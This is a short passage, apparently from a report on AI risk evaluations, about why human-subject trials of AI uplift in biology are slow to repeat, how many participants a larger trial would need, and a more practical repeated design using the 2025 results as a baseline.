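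Biology remains the hardest area to retest, because a trial with people takes months. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already available. A larger trial would take even longer. It would need roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. A more practical design would give small groups one or two tasks at a time, repeat the trial with each major new model or tool, and count the intermediate steps people complete, where the 2025 trial showed its clearest differences. The 2025 results can serve as the baseline.
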